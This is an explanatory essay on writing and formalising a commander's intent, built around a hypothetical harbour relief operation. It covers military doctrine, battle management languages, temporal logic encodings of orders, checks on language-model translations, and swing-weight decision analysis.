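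One phrase can belong in two rows. "Safe", for example, may be vague by accident, by design, or because no government has thought about it. If the commander asks her superiors what "safe" means, they will probably just restate the phrase at greater length. She will learn more by describing the choice between sailing convoys now, at some risk to a ship, and waiting for clearance while people ashore go short of supplies. If her superiors state a firm preference, the gap was an oversight. If they say the wording is "as agreed", it was probably deliberate. If they ask for more detail on both options, that suggests they are still deciding. Silence could mean any of these, and the staff should not record it as consent.

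Pressing for clarity can do harm when the ambiguity is deliberate. In 1967 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 242, which called for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text does not say "the territories" or "all territories", and governments have argued ever since about how much land it covers. A version that settled the point would probably not have passed. The harbour governments may have avoided saying whose permission the ships need because an answer would recognise one party's authority over the port. A staff officer who demands an answer could cause a member to leave the force.

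When nobody has yet formed an aim, the staff may need to draw up options first. Kendrick (2018) argues in *Vice Versa*, an essay on American doctrine for the Modern War Institute at West Point, that civilian leaders rarely begin their deliberations able to state the future they want. They want to see several approaches first, with the opportunities, drawbacks and risks of each, whereas the traditional military process works towards a single course of action. If he is right, a staff that waits for an end state before drawing up options may wait indefinitely, because its leaders need the options in order to form the aim. The leaders will choose from what they are shown, which gives the staff a good deal of influence over the result and is a reason to include at least one option that the commander dislikes.

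The commander can leave a gap in the guidance open only for a time. She can start by surveying the outer channel, talking to both parties and loading the relief ships, since these steps would serve the escort, clearance and negotiation plans alike. But once the loaded ships are off the harbour, waiting any longer means accepting delay in exchange for safety. By then she needs either a decision from her governments or their explicit permission to make it herself.

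### Writing the intent

The commander's intent goes to people who were not in the room for any of this. At a minimum, NATO wants it to cover the following:

- the purpose of the main activities, expressed as conditions and objectives;
- whether those activities run at the same time or in sequence;
- the risks the commander accepts and those she does not;
- how the intent relates to the higher-level objectives.

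It must also respect the law and state clearly how the force will treat the protection of civilians. A first version for the harbour might read:

> Relief ships will enter, unload and leave unharmed, under arrangements that both parties to the ceasefire tolerate. We will survey the channel and talk to the parties at the same time. I accept a slower start to keep ships out of unsurveyed water. We will not enter waters the ceasefire closes to us. The safety of civilians on the quays and in small boats comes before the schedule. This supports our governments' aim of getting relief ashore while the ceasefire holds.

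Most of this is uncontroversial, but the third sentence trades delay against safety. The governments have not settled that trade-off, and the requirement to list accepted risks has made this visible. Deleting the sentence would make the document smoother, but each of the commander's captains would then have to guess how to weigh the two. She does better to keep the sentence and tell her superiors that it is her proposal.

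Commanders also go wrong by putting too much in an intent statement. One brigade commander at the US Army's National Training Center wrote a long statement that consisted mostly of method, telling each subordinate unit what to do. A battalion that found a better way to achieve the brigade's purpose would have failed to follow the intent.

### What mission command can and cannot fill

That brigade commander was working against the principle that intent is supposed to serve. Under mission command, which NATO describes as "centralised intent and decentralised execution", a commander states the purpose and lets subordinates choose the method. The idea is usually traced to the nineteenth-century Prussian army. Subordinates are given this freedom because they can see things that headquarters cannot and may be unable to call back. The Marine Corps Association's *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare*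 concludes that commanders have a greater duty to issue clear intent when communications are likely to fail.

Suppose one of the parties radios the survey ship's captain to stop. If she knows only her task, she has to carry on or abandon it. If she also knows from the intent that both parties must tolerate the arrangements, she can withdraw a short distance, report the call, and survey a stretch that nobody objects to, even though her commander did not foresee the call.

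Now suppose that stopping will delay the relief ships for another week. Under the commander's intent, she is to get relief ashore and preserve the ceasefire, but these aims now conflict. She will have to choose between them, and another captain might reasonably choose differently. Mission command works well when orders leave the method open, but when the purpose is underspecified, it leaves whoever is on the spot to choose between readings. A single sentence stating which aim takes priority would help her more than a fuller description of either.

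### Shattuck and Woods's experiment

All this depends on subordinates drawing the conclusions their commander would have drawn. Shattuck and Woods (2000) tested this with serving American officers in a simulation reported in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*. Four battalion commanders each received a brigade order and wrote a battalion order from it, including a statement of intent. Their sixteen company commanders worked from those orders. The researchers then presented each company commander with two developments that the plan did not cover, asked what he would do, and compared his answer with his battalion commander's intent.

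Shattuck and Woods found that the company commanders matched their superior's intent in 11 of 32 situations (34 per cent). Those who succeeded tended to start by establishing where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred specifically to the procedures and the intent statement in the battalion order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring companies before acting.

This study is small given how heavily people often rely on it. Even if the 32 cases had been independent, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 20 and 52 per cent. The uncertainty is greater than that because each battalion commander's writing affected several cases. Everyone had an intent statement, so the result cannot show whether such statements help. A mismatch is also not always a mistake, since a company commander may have had a better idea than his superior, and armies delegate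 partly for that reason.

The low figure makes it hard to believe that a doctrinally correct paragraph is enough to convey an aim. These officers belonged to the same units and had much the same training, so a planning tool that receives only the written paragraph has less to go on than they did. The overall rate does not show whether the failure occurred when the battalion commander formed or communicated his intent, or when the company commander interpreted or acted on it.

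Later researchers studied the interpretation stage in an experiment that the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored with the Singapore Armed Forces. They used true-or-false questions to check people's understanding during an exercise. This is quicker than comparing decisions and can expose a misunderstanding before it matters, but the test is also easier to pass. A captain can correctly answer "true" to "the ceasefire must hold" and still not know what to do when the radio call comes. Commanders commonly ask subordinates to explain an order back to them before an operation, and the experiment suggests also asking how they would handle a couple of unexpected situations.

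### The dispute over end states

An intent statement normally includes an end state, and some American officers think this concept does harm above the level of a single operation. In Kendrick's view, joint doctrine implied that reaching a "military end state" would lead to a favourable political situation, without explaining how, and encouraged commanders to expect another organisation to take over afterwards. He argues that keeping gains takes continued military effort, so the sense of completion an end state gives can be irrelevant to whether the policy succeeds. He accepts that the concept may be "a good servant" in constructing an individual operation.

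The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Concept for Integrated Campaigning* (2018) had made a similar case four months earlier. It objects that strategists who plan around a military end state, or around criteria for stopping, assume "an unrealistically fixed political environment", in which guidance is explicit and everyone knows the limits of time, place and policy beforehand. The concept's glossary restricts a military end state to the success criteria of a specific operation. A strategic objective becomes "an elastic political value" that keeps evolving. This fairly describes Washington's objectives in Korea, but nobody could use it to tell whether an objective had been met.

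The Joint Chiefs of Staff offer terms for degrees of ambition to replace a fixed end state. In competition short of armed conflict, for example, a government that chooses to "contest" does the best it can within its means and accepts that the competitor may make further gains. To "counter" is to allow no further gains, and to "improve" is to seek a better position by all measures short of those likely to start a war. The Joint Chiefs point out that forces told to "improve" the American position against Russia in eastern Ukraine would act quite differently from forces told to "contest" it. Such an instruction rules out some readings of a vague aim, and politicians may find it easier to give than a list of final conditions. But it doesn't specify what to sacrifice when two aims conflict, which is the difficulty at the harbour.

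People argue for a fixed end state largely because it helps them control an operation. NATO wants an end state that is understandable and achievable because it provides the ultimate criteria for ending the alliance's activities in a crisis region. Without one, a force can always find something else useful to do. Legislatures also want a goal they can hold governments to. The German parliament, for instance, usually authorises deployments for a year at a time, and ministers who seek an extension have to explain what remains to be done. In 1984 the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, set six tests for sending troops into combat. One required clearly defined political and military objectives, and another required the government to continually reassess the relationship between those objectives and the forces committed to them.

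NATO likewise expects its commanders to keep checking whether the original end state is still valid and attainable. Both camps therefore expect aims to change, and the critics accept end states for individual operations. They disagree about whether governments can usually describe an acceptable conclusion before sending forces. NATO's definition, which places the end state at the political level, works only if they can, while Kendrick and the Joint Chiefs think leaders discover much of what they want as they go.

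The Joint Chiefs of Staff appeal here to "the actual historical experience of American wars", but they do not count cases, and the well-known ones can be read as supporting either side. The coalition of 1991 stopped when it reached its end state, but American aircraft then patrolled over Iraq until the invasion of 2003. Supporters of end states can say that having one prevented a march on Baghdad. Kendrick could reply that reaching it ended only the operation, and that the policy continued for another twelve years.

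Doctrine still uses the end state despite its critics. A reviewer in War on the Rocks complained that a revised edition of the joint planning manual offered "more of the same design elements", including the military end state. An article from NDU Press (2025) reported "quite a bit of confusion" about the word "campaigning", whose meaning has shifted since it suggested vast combat operations such as the Normandy landings. NATO's 2026 manual still lists the desired end state first among its design concepts.

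At the harbour, the governments could reasonably fix an end state for the operation, such as a surveyed channel and a port authority able to run it, and leave their longer-term policy towards the two parties open. The commander would then know when to send her ships home, but she still wouldn't know whether to escort, clear or negotiate, because all three plans could reach that end state. The plans differ in how long people ashore go hungry, how much danger the crews face and how much strain the ceasefire bears, and the end state doesn't specify any of these.

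## Putting intent into a form software can read

The harbour commander's intent is a paragraph of English. Her captains can work from it, though the company commanders in Shattuck and Woods's experiment matched their superior's intent only about a third of the time. A planning program has to test candidate plans against that intent. A modern language model can interpret the English directly, but it may rate the same plan differently on two occasions, and the staff cannot easily see which sentence led it to reject the plan. A formal version, written in symbols with fixed rules, gives the same result every time and lets a program identify the rule that a plan breaks.

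Engineers have worked on formal languages for military orders since about 1999, largely so that a headquarters could send one order to its units and to a training simulation without anyone retyping it. Tasks, timings and limits encode well. Trade-offs encode poorly because they need a number that nobody has chosen, and purposes encode poorly because nobody can say exactly when a force has achieved them.

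### Who, what, where, when and why

Hieb, Tolk and colleagues (2004), in *Extensible Battle Management Language (XBML)*, complained that the most critical information in command, including the commander's intent, was sent as free text. People can cope with its ambiguities, but the software of the time could not. Their remedy was Battle Management Language (BML), an unambiguous language for sending orders and situation reports to real units, simulated units and robots. By early 2003 a US Army prototype could represent a real brigade order from the National Training Center. Hieb and colleagues described BML as a "digitized commander's intent", but the language has not fully lived up to that description.

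BML builds an order from the answers to five questions. For the survey of the outer channel they might be:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who | The force headquarters gives the order; the survey ship carries it out |
| What | Survey |
| Where | The outer channel |
| When | Start by 06:00 on day 2; finish before the first convoy sails |
| Why | To enable the first convoy |

Even these questions need refining. Tolk, Blais and colleagues (2009), in *Conceptual Requirements for Command and Control Languages*, point out that "where" could mean the location of the ship or the location of the work. How much detail "what" requires depends on the recipient, since a trained crew needs only the word "survey" but a simple robot needs every movement spelled out.

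Five answers also don't make an order until there are rules for combining them. The linguist Ulrich Schade and Michael Hieb wrote such rules in their Command and Control Lexical Grammar. In simplified form, its rule for a task is:

Task → Verb, Tasker, Taskee, Affected, Where, Start-When, End-When, Why, Label

The tasker gives the order, the taskee carries it out, and "affected" is whatever the task acts on. "Lexical" means that the verb determines which other parts an order needs. "March", for instance, needs a route, while "occupy" needs a place. The label names the task so that other orders can refer to it. Hieb and Schade (2007) recognised a tension between making a language for intent unambiguous enough for a machine to process and making it expressive enough to convey a commander's goals.

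*Language Representations Based on C-BML and Their Processing* (Dedera and Benčík, 2016) describes a working grammar for military orders in Slovak, written with tools that programmers normally use to build compilers. The grammar has 37 rules and covers four tasks: attack, march, occupy and delay the enemy. A program checks that an order follows the rules and converts it into XML, a format in which tags mark what each piece of text is.

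In the sample order, a platoon must start delaying an enemy squad no later than 08:15 on 11 April 2016 and must not finish before 10:30 on 11 April 2014. The second year is presumably a mistake, but the program converted the order anyway because the grammar covers only the format of dates, not whether they are consistent with each other.

Two of the 37 rules deal with "why". One allows any string of characters, and the other allows the field to be left blank. An officer could enter "restore confidence in the port" or something unrelated to the operation, and the program would process either. A blank field also loses information, because it looks the same whether it results from an oversight, a withheld decision or a decision nobody has made.

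### Three phases and a replacement

The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization (SISO), a body of industry, academic and government members, set out to turn BML into an international standard. It approved work on a Coalition Battle Management Language (C-BML) in March 2006. *Coalition Battle Management Language (C-BML) Phase 1 Specification Development* (Blais, Diallo and colleagues, 2008) lays out the plan in three phases.

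| Phase | What it was meant to add | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data model | A shared vocabulary for the five questions | Passed its ballot by 2013 and became a standard in 2014 |
| 2. Grammar | Rules for building valid plans, orders and reports | Drafting began in 2011, but C-BML gave way to its successor first |
| 3. Ontology | Formal meanings, so that different systems draw the same conclusions | The successor took up the idea |

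At the harbour, the first phase would give two navies' systems the same code for "channel". The second would reject an order that names the channel as the one telling the survey ship to move. The third would add an ontology, a formal account of what kinds of thing exist in some field and how they relate to one another. A program could then work out that a relief ship is a ship, so a rule about ships applies to it.

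The first phase of developing the Coalition Battle Management Language took more than six years. In *Implementing a Standards Development Framework for the Coalition Battle Management Language*, Heffner and Gupton (2013) attributed much of the difficulty to the lack of an agreed list of what users needed across land, air and sea and at several levels of command. They also noted that rules of engagement and commander's intent were still usually written as free text, and thought it unclear whether simulations at the time required either as an input.

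Many simulations probably did not need the "why" in an order. A simulated survey ship surveys the channel because the order tells it to, and it would do so just as well if the reason were deleted. The designers of C-BML therefore had little pressure from their main customers to give the "why" a function. Tolk and colleagues state explicitly that BML communicates the results of a decision and is "not part of the cognitive process". That is sensible for a messaging standard, but a decision-support system that compares plans has to start work before a decision is made.

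C2SIM, short for Command and Control Systems to Simulation Systems Interoperation, replaced C-BML in 2020. It also replaced a companion language for setting up the starting situation in a simulation, as Reece and Ruth (2019) had said it would. Its core data model is an ontology, which C-BML had scheduled for its last phase. *Preparing for Operational Use of C2-Simulation Interoperation* describes extensions to this core, including a layer for land operations. The developers wanted this work to restore what the two older languages could do and to serve as a pattern for later extensions.

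According to *C2SIM in nutshell*, a guide from the Dutch research organisation TNO, the standard specifies what information systems exchange but not how they transport it. Two navies' systems could therefore both record that an order's purpose is to restore confidence in the port, but that would not enable either system to assess whether a plan served that purpose.

### Breaking intent into parts

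Researchers who have tried to model intent as well as tasks generally start from the three parts into which the US Army divides a commander's intent: the expanded purpose, the key tasks and the end state. The key tasks are the easiest to model, since BML already handles tasks. *An Operational Decision Support Model using BML* (Gustavsson, 2009) concentrated on the end state and how to reach it. In its Operations Intent and Effects Model, a decision-maker looks at the initial state and forms an intent, which describes an end state. Effects bring about the end state, actions cause the effects, and an order describes the actions, so a planner can work backwards from the end state to the order. *The Operations Intent and Effects Model* (2013) later argued that people and software both need to interpret a shared intent, because missions are uncertain and the organisations taking part may change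 once they begin.

Gustavsson's example includes a Swedish harbour, Oxelösund, and the nearby Skavsta airport. The end state in words requires the airport to be usable by the force's own aircraft, and says that direct fire, surface-to-air missiles and mortars "can not affect the airport". In the formal version, this becomes three statements that must be true from a given time:

1. The airport is operational.
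2. The force's aircraft are operational there.
3. There is no report of mortar fire there.

The first two are close to the original. The third is weaker, because an enemy who is holding fire with mortars in range satisfies the formal statement but not the English one. The formal statement also omits direct fire and missiles, which an engineer could easily add. The difference between "cannot" and "has not" is harder to capture. A program can count reports of mortar fire, but it needs a great deal of other information to establish that the enemy is unable to fire.

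The model also suggests actions. To suppress the mortars, the force could destroy, disrupt or divert the enemy company, using either a mechanised infantry company or two Gripen fighter jets. Gustavsson gives each combination an illustrative likelihood of success:

| Action | Infantry company | Two fighter jets |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy | 60% | 90% |
| Disrupt | 60% | 20% |
| Divert | 40% | 10% |

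If only the likelihood of success mattered, the jets should destroy the company. But Gustavsson adds a fourth part to the intent, called "expressives", which records the commander's style. If her use of force is "low", the software should favour disrupting or diverting the company. The best remaining choice is then for the infantry to disrupt it, with a 60 per cent chance of success instead of 90.

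The commander may well think this worthwhile, but "low" doesn't convey that. The same word would apply if the gentler option had a 10 per cent chance of success. It gives the direction of her preference but not how much chance of success she would give up for it. The software needs that information whenever the gentler option is also less reliable.

A more recent project, George Mason University's *Intent-based Networking for Distributed Command and Control (IBODC2)*, borrows an idea from computer networking, in which an administrator states the result she wants and software works out the settings. The project expresses a commander's intent through an ontology built on two widely used general ones, then processes that intent with first-order logic and Allen's interval algebra. First-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", can express a rule such as "every ship that enters has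 permission".

Allen's algebra describes how two periods of time relate. Tolk and colleagues list seven relations: before, meets, overlaps, during, starts, finishes and equals. Counting reversed forms, such as "after", there are thirteen. These relations let a program reason about order without exact times. If clearance comes before the first convoy, and the convoy comes before the handover to the port authority, then clearance comes before the handover.

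The algebra also exposes loose wording. In the commander's draft intent for the harbour, the force surveys the channel and talks to the parties "at the same time". That could mean that the two activities start and end together, that the survey takes place during the talks, or only that they overlap. She probably doesn't mind which, and the encoding can permit all three, but someone has to notice the ambiguity and ask her.

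*Intent-based Networking for Distributed Command-and-Control Systems* (Raz, Hieb and colleagues, 2025) presents a conceptual framework from George Mason University that uses graph theory and multi-attribute utility theory to choose among ways to achieve the intent. Multi-attribute utility theory scores options on several attributes and combines the scores using weights. In this design, logic can eliminate plans that break a rule, but comparing the remaining plans requires weights that the ontology does not supply.

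### How temporal logic works

Orders are full of words such as "until", "always" and "from day 10". Temporal logic extends ordinary logic to handle them. Philosophers developed it to study tense, and since the late 1970s computer scientists have used it to check that programs behave. In the simplest kind, time is a series of steps, here days, and each basic statement is either true or false on each day. Four operators connect the days:

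- **G** *p*: *p* is true today and on every later day.
- **F** *p*: *p* is true today or on some later day.
- **X** *p*: *p* is true tomorrow.
- *p* **U** *q*: *q* becomes true on some day, and *p* is true every day until then.

Let *e* mean "a relief ship enters" and *c* mean "the channel is clear". With ¬ for "not", the order "no relief ship enters until the channel is clear" becomes:

¬*e* **U** *c*

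This formula is slightly stronger than the English. The standard "until" requires the channel to become clear eventually, so a force that kept every ship out but never cleared the channel would violate it. If the commander meant only to keep ships out, the staff should use a weaker version of "until" that doesn't require the channel to ever become clear. English uses the same word for both, and most readers don't notice the difference.

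### Encoding one harbour sentence

Suppose the staff want to encode this sentence: "Relief ships enter daily from day 10, and no ship enters an uncleared channel." Count the first day of the operation as day 1. Let *r* mean that at least one relief ship enters that day, and *u* that some ship enters a channel that is uncleared at the time. With ∧ for "and", the sentence becomes:

**X**⁹ **G** *r* ∧ **G** ¬*u*

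The nine **X**s move the starting point from day 1 to day 10. From then on, *r* must be true every day. The second half of the formula applies from day 1 and means that *u* must never be true.

To evaluate *r* and *u*, the software needs to look inside them, which takes first-order logic. Here ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", and → means "if … then". The letters *s*, *k*, *t* and *d* stand for a ship, a channel, a time and a day:

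∀*d* ≥ 10 ∃*s* ∃*k* ∃*t*: Relief(*s*) ∧ OnDay(*t*, *d*) ∧ Enters(*s*, *k*, *t*)

∀*s* ∀*k* ∀*t*: Enters(*s*, *k*, *t*) → Cleared(*k*, *t*)

The first line requires a relief ship to enter every day from day 10. The second requires a channel to be clear whenever any ship enters it. Given a list of planned movements and clearance times, a program can check both lines. If a plan sends a tug through the southern channel at 14:00 on day 4 and the minehunters will not finish there until day 6, the program can report that the tug's movement breaks the second line.

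This is a real success, and it is the sort of sentence that formal languages are good at. Tolk and colleagues stress that machines need prohibitions spelled out as "negative tasks", such as an order not to cross a certain line, and the second formula does that. Writing the sentence out also forces the staff to decide several things that the English left open:

- "Relief ships" is plural. The formula accepts one ship a day, however small.
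- "From day 10" has no end. As it stands, the force must bring in relief forever, so the staff should add a stopping point, such as the handover to the port authority.
- "No ship" includes the minehunters. If they have to enter a channel to clear it, the second line prevents them from doing so, no channel ever becomes clear, and the first line fails on day 10. The staff need to exempt them.
- "Cleared" needs a standard. Minehunting rarely gives certainty, and navies commonly express the result as a percentage of mines removed.

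The commander can settle the first three in a minute, but the fourth is harder. A standard of 80 per cent would let convoys sail sooner than one of 99 per cent, at greater risk to the crews. The governments have not settled that trade-off, and an engineer defining the technical term might settle it for them without realising.

The prohibition also removes one of the three original options. Escorting convoys in now means taking them through an uncleared channel, so the software would discard that plan before comparing it with the others. That is correct if the governments have ruled out such a risk. If the staff only suggested the rule, they should mark it as provisional, or the escort plan will disappear from the list without explanation.

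The two halves of the sentence can also conflict. If clearing the channel takes longer than nine days, no plan can satisfy both. The program can prove this, which is useful to know on day 1. It can't help the staff choose between missing a few days' deliveries and sending ships through a partly cleared channel, because the logic treats both simply as failures. To compare them, somebody has to give each one a weight for how bad it is.

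### Where "restore confidence in the port" gets stuck

The order "restore confidence in the port" is easy to write as a formula. If *q* means "confidence in the port is restored", the order becomes **F** *q*, or "eventually *q*". A program can manipulate this formula correctly, but it can't determine whether *q* is true unless someone specifies how.

Tolk and colleagues met a milder version of this difficulty. For a condition such as "the logistical situation is sufficient to enable the attack", someone has to define a function with thresholds, and the amount of fuel that counts as enough varies with terrain, weather and the type of operation. Defining that function may take a lot of work, but everyone agrees that they should measure fuel and that more of it brings the situation closer to sufficient.

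Confidence has no such agreed quantity. It might be the confidence of the shipowners, their insurers, the dock workers or the people ashore, and these groups' confidence can move in opposite directions. Warships alongside the quay may reassure an insurer and frighten the dock workers. "Restore" also implies a return to an earlier level, which could be that of the week before the fighting or of some better year. And since **F** sets no deadline, the force could fail for months without violating the formula. The staff could replace confidence with something countable, such as the number of shipping lines calling each week, but the formula would then encode that count rather than the purpose.

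BML does allow the "why" of a task to be more than a free string. In the version that Gustavsson uses, it can take the form "in order to" followed by a verb and the action or object it affects. The staff could record that the survey is meant to enable the convoys, and that the convoys are meant to restore confidence. A program can use the first link to flag that the survey may no longer be needed if the commander cancels the convoys.

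The second link leads to a phrase that the program cannot interpret. Suppose the survey ship's captain learns that working at night with searchlights alarms the town. She can see at once that this is bad for confidence in the port, although her order contained nothing about searchlights. The program has stored the same words, but without a rule connecting searchlights to confidence, it has no grounds for preferring a survey by day. The staff could add that rule, and another after each new surprise, but the captain needed the purpose because her commander could not list the surprises in advance.

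### Translating orders with a language model

A language model can make the captain's inference. If asked whether searchlights might damage confidence in the port, it will probably give a sensible answer, so software can now do more with the "why" field than store it. But the answer depends on how the model interprets "confidence", and the staff lose the fixed verdicts that made a formal version attractive. A natural compromise is to have the model translate the English into formulas once, have people check them, and use those formulas from then on.

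Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues (2025) built an earlier tool with a similar approach, described in *How a machine can understand the command intent*, which first appeared online in 2022, before the current generation of language models. The software finds the relevant information in a freely written intent and shows the commander a visual summary of its interpretation. It then produces a computable measure of how effective a plan would be, so that a simulator can score many plans against the intent. Schadd and colleagues also proposed a numerical measure of how well a machine has understood an intent, and tried the tool with platoon commanders of the Dutch 11th Airmobile Brigade. The officers were "positively surprised" by how much it understood and liked the visual summary. Their reaction is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the tool misinterprets an intent.

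Today's models can translate the harbour sentence into temporal logic in seconds. Error rates for translating real operation orders are hard to find, partly because armed forces keep most of the orders secret. Even a model that translated 98 per cent of sentences correctly would get all of a 50-sentence order right only about 36 per cent of the time, if its errors were independent (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

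The errors can also be hard to see. Here is a plausible mistranslation of the harbour sentence:

**X**⁹ **G** (*r* ∧ ¬*u*)

The incorrect formula contains the same symbols as the correct one, apart from one **G** and a pair of brackets. But "from day 10" applies to both halves, so ships may enter uncleared channels for the first nine days. An officer who can't read logic would approve it, and even one who can might do so when tired.

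The staff can check candidate formulas by asking the commander about particular cases for which two formulas give different answers. They might ask, "On day 4 a tug enters the uncleared southern channel. Is that allowed?" She can answer without knowing formal logic, and her answer rules out one of the formulas. This is much like asking a subordinate how he would handle an unexpected situation. Software can generate the cases. It is a better check than asking the model to translate the formula back into English, which may not help because the model could produce the original sentence again.

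That method works only when the commander has an answer. Suppose a tool such as Schadd and colleagues' turns the order "get relief moving without giving either party a reason to resume fighting" into a score. The score has to give some weight to faster relief relative to a safer ceasefire, but the commander has no weighting in mind to check it against. The translation would then be neither right nor wrong, so it could not be counted in an error rate.

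## Choosing measures and weights

A commander who has no weighting in mind can still work one out using a standard method from decision analysis. Analysts break the aim into attributes, the separate respects in which outcomes matter, and score every plan on each one. To set the weights, they ask what she would give up on one attribute to gain on another. The arithmetic takes a few minutes. Problems usually arise when someone asks the question about weights badly, or scores whatever is easy to count instead of what the governments want.

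### The additive value function

The usual formula for combining the scores is the additive value function:

V(*a*) = Σ *w*ᵢ × *v*ᵢ(*a*), summed over all attributes *i*

Here *v*ᵢ(*a*) is plan *a*'s score on attribute *i*, from 0 for the worst level under consideration to 1 for the best. The weight *w*ᵢ is how much a move from worst to best on that attribute matters compared with the same move on another attribute, and the weights add up to 1.

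V is one way to build U, the rule for how good an outcome is. Strictly, V ranks only outcomes that are certain. For uncertain outcomes, Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, points to a related method in which people choose between gambles, though he adds that many find these choices confusing. The harbour example avoids such choices by treating each plan's outcome as known. All its figures are invented.

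| Attribute | Scores 0 | Scores 1 | Escort now | Clear first | Negotiated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief delivered in 30 days | Nothing | 10,000 tonnes | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Safety | 50 people hurt | Nobody hurt | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Durability of the ceasefire | Collapses at once | Lasts ten months | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

These scores rise in proportion to the quantities, so 3,000 tonnes scores 0.3. This treats every tonne as equally valuable, a judgement that is doubtful if the first shipments prevent starvation and the last ones fill warehouses. An analyst can test it by asking the commander what tonnage would be worth half as much as the full delivery. If the answer is 3,000 tonnes, that quantity should score 0.5.

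Adding up scores is valid only if the attributes are preferentially independent. With three attributes, this means the trade-off the commander will accept between any two must not depend on the level of the third. The condition concerns her preferences, not whether one attribute affects another. Early relief might well make the ceasefire last longer, and the staff can include that in their forecast without violating the condition.

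Independence may also fail in the harbour example for another reason. The commander might refuse to endanger anyone for an extra 1,000 tonnes this month if the ceasefire will last nine months, because ships can bring it later, but accept the danger if the ceasefire will last only three. Morton suggests that such a failure often means the attributes reflect a more basic value. A house buyer who stops caring about a nearby swimming pool once there is a park probably wants somewhere to exercise. The harbour staff could likewise replace tonnes landed in 30 days with people adequately fed over the year, which takes later ships into account. Sometimes a different formula is the better remedy. Health economists multiply years of life by quality of life, because gaining zero years is worth nothing, however good the health. The harbour example still assumes independence to keep the arithmetic simple.

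### Asking for weights

Analysts ask about swings, which are moves from the worst level of a measure to the best, because people cannot usefully say whether relief or safety matters more until somebody specifies how much of each.

The commander imagines a plan that does as badly as possible on everything: no relief arrives, 50 people are hurt and the ceasefire collapses at once. She may raise one attribute to its best level. Suppose she picks relief, which then gets 100 points. She judges the swing in safety three-quarters as valuable, and the swing in the ceasefire the same, so each gets 75. Dividing by the total of 250 gives weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the plans score:

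- escort now: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.57
- clear first: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.62
- negotiated passage: 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.60

The analyst should then turn the weights back into quantities. With these weights, sparing one person from injury counts the same as 150 tonnes of supplies, and an extra month of ceasefire the same as 750 tonnes. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) describes a value trade-off this way, as the gain on one objective that compensates for a loss on another. If the commander finds the figure of 150 tonnes unacceptable, she should change the weights. Her governments could also debate a figure in tonnes more easily than a weight of 0.3.

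A weight is meaningful only in relation to the range of its attribute. Suppose an officer rescales relief so that the worst of the three plans, at 3,000 tonnes, scores 0 and the best, at 9,000, scores 1. The plans and the commander's wishes have not changed, but the scale now covers 6,000 tonnes instead of 10,000, so the weight on relief should fall from 0.4 to 0.24 while the others stay at 0.3 each. (The weights no longer add up to 1, which affects the totals but not the ranking.) Clearance then still leads negotiation by 0.02 and the escorts by 0.05. If the officer leaves the weight at 0.4 because relief is "the most important thing", the recommendation changes from clearance to the escorts, which score 0.61 against 0.55 for clearance and 0.48 for negotiation.

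People make this mistake easily. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments in which people who stated importance directly gave weights that ignored the ranges. In *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, Parnell and Trainor (2009) found that their students at West Point said they understood swing weights, then went back to weighting by importance when the measures were familiar. Their remedy is a grid with importance along the top and range of variation down the side. Officers have to place each measure in a cell before they give it a weight, which also leaves a record of their reasons. The Army used the grid in 2005 to value about 100 installations when deciding which bases to close. Three experienced analysts needed several hours just to define the grid's categories.

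### How much the answer depends on the weights

Clearance wins by 0.02, which is not much for a decision about people's lives. To see how firm the result is, let *w* be the weight on relief and split the remainder equally between the other two attributes. The totals become:

- escort now: 0.35 + 0.55*w*
- clear first: 0.70 − 0.20*w*
- negotiated passage: 0.80 − 0.50*w*

Clearance ranks first only when *w* is between about 0.33 and 0.47. Negotiation ranks first at lower values and the escorts at higher ones. Negotiation also moves ahead of clearance if relief stays at 0.4 and more than 0.05 of the weight moves from safety to the ceasefire.

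With the equal split, clearance is the right choice as long as the commander's governments value sparing one person from injury at about 115 to 200 tonnes of relief. She therefore doesn't need an exact weight from them, and they might be able to agree on the range without agreeing on a number.

Governments might also disagree more widely about the weights. For groups, Parnell and Trainor recommend that each member spread 100 points over the measures, that members with unusual weights explain them, and that the group then vote again and average the results. Suppose one government gives relief a weight of 0.6, which favours the escorts, and another gives it 0.2, which favours negotiation. The average is 0.4, and clearance ranks first. That could be a decent compromise, since clearance is second on both lists. But neither government has chosen it, and a staff that entered only the average would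 no longer see the dispute. Planners can keep both sets of weights and compare the plans under each. Parnell and Trainor record disagreements that the group can't resolve, then check whether they change the preferred option.

### The decision matrices that staffs use

Military staffs usually compare plans with a simpler tool, the decision matrix, which has a row for each criterion and a column for each plan. *ATP 5-0.2-1 (2020)*, a US Army reference guide for staff officers, describes four ways to fill it in. The staff can briefly note advantages and disadvantages, rank the plans on each criterion and add up the ranks, or give each plan a plus or a minus. They can also score the worst plan 0 and the best 100, then place the others in proportion.

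Ranking is popular because it is easy. Marine Corps University's *6-16 Rank Comparison*, a training slide, recommends it as a way to minimise "perceptual bias and intuitive insight". But ranking ignores how much the options differ. The Army guide warns that if the criteria are fuel and casualties, a gallon of fuel can count as much as a casualty, since coming second on either carries the same one-point penalty.

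At the harbour, the ranks add up to 5 for clearance, 6 for negotiation and 7 for the escorts, so clearance wins with the lowest total. The additive model also favours clearance, but ranking makes the choice look much safer than it is. When the remaining weight is again split equally, clearance wins under ranking for any weight on relief above 0 and below 0.6, whereas under the additive model it wins only between 0.33 and 0.47.

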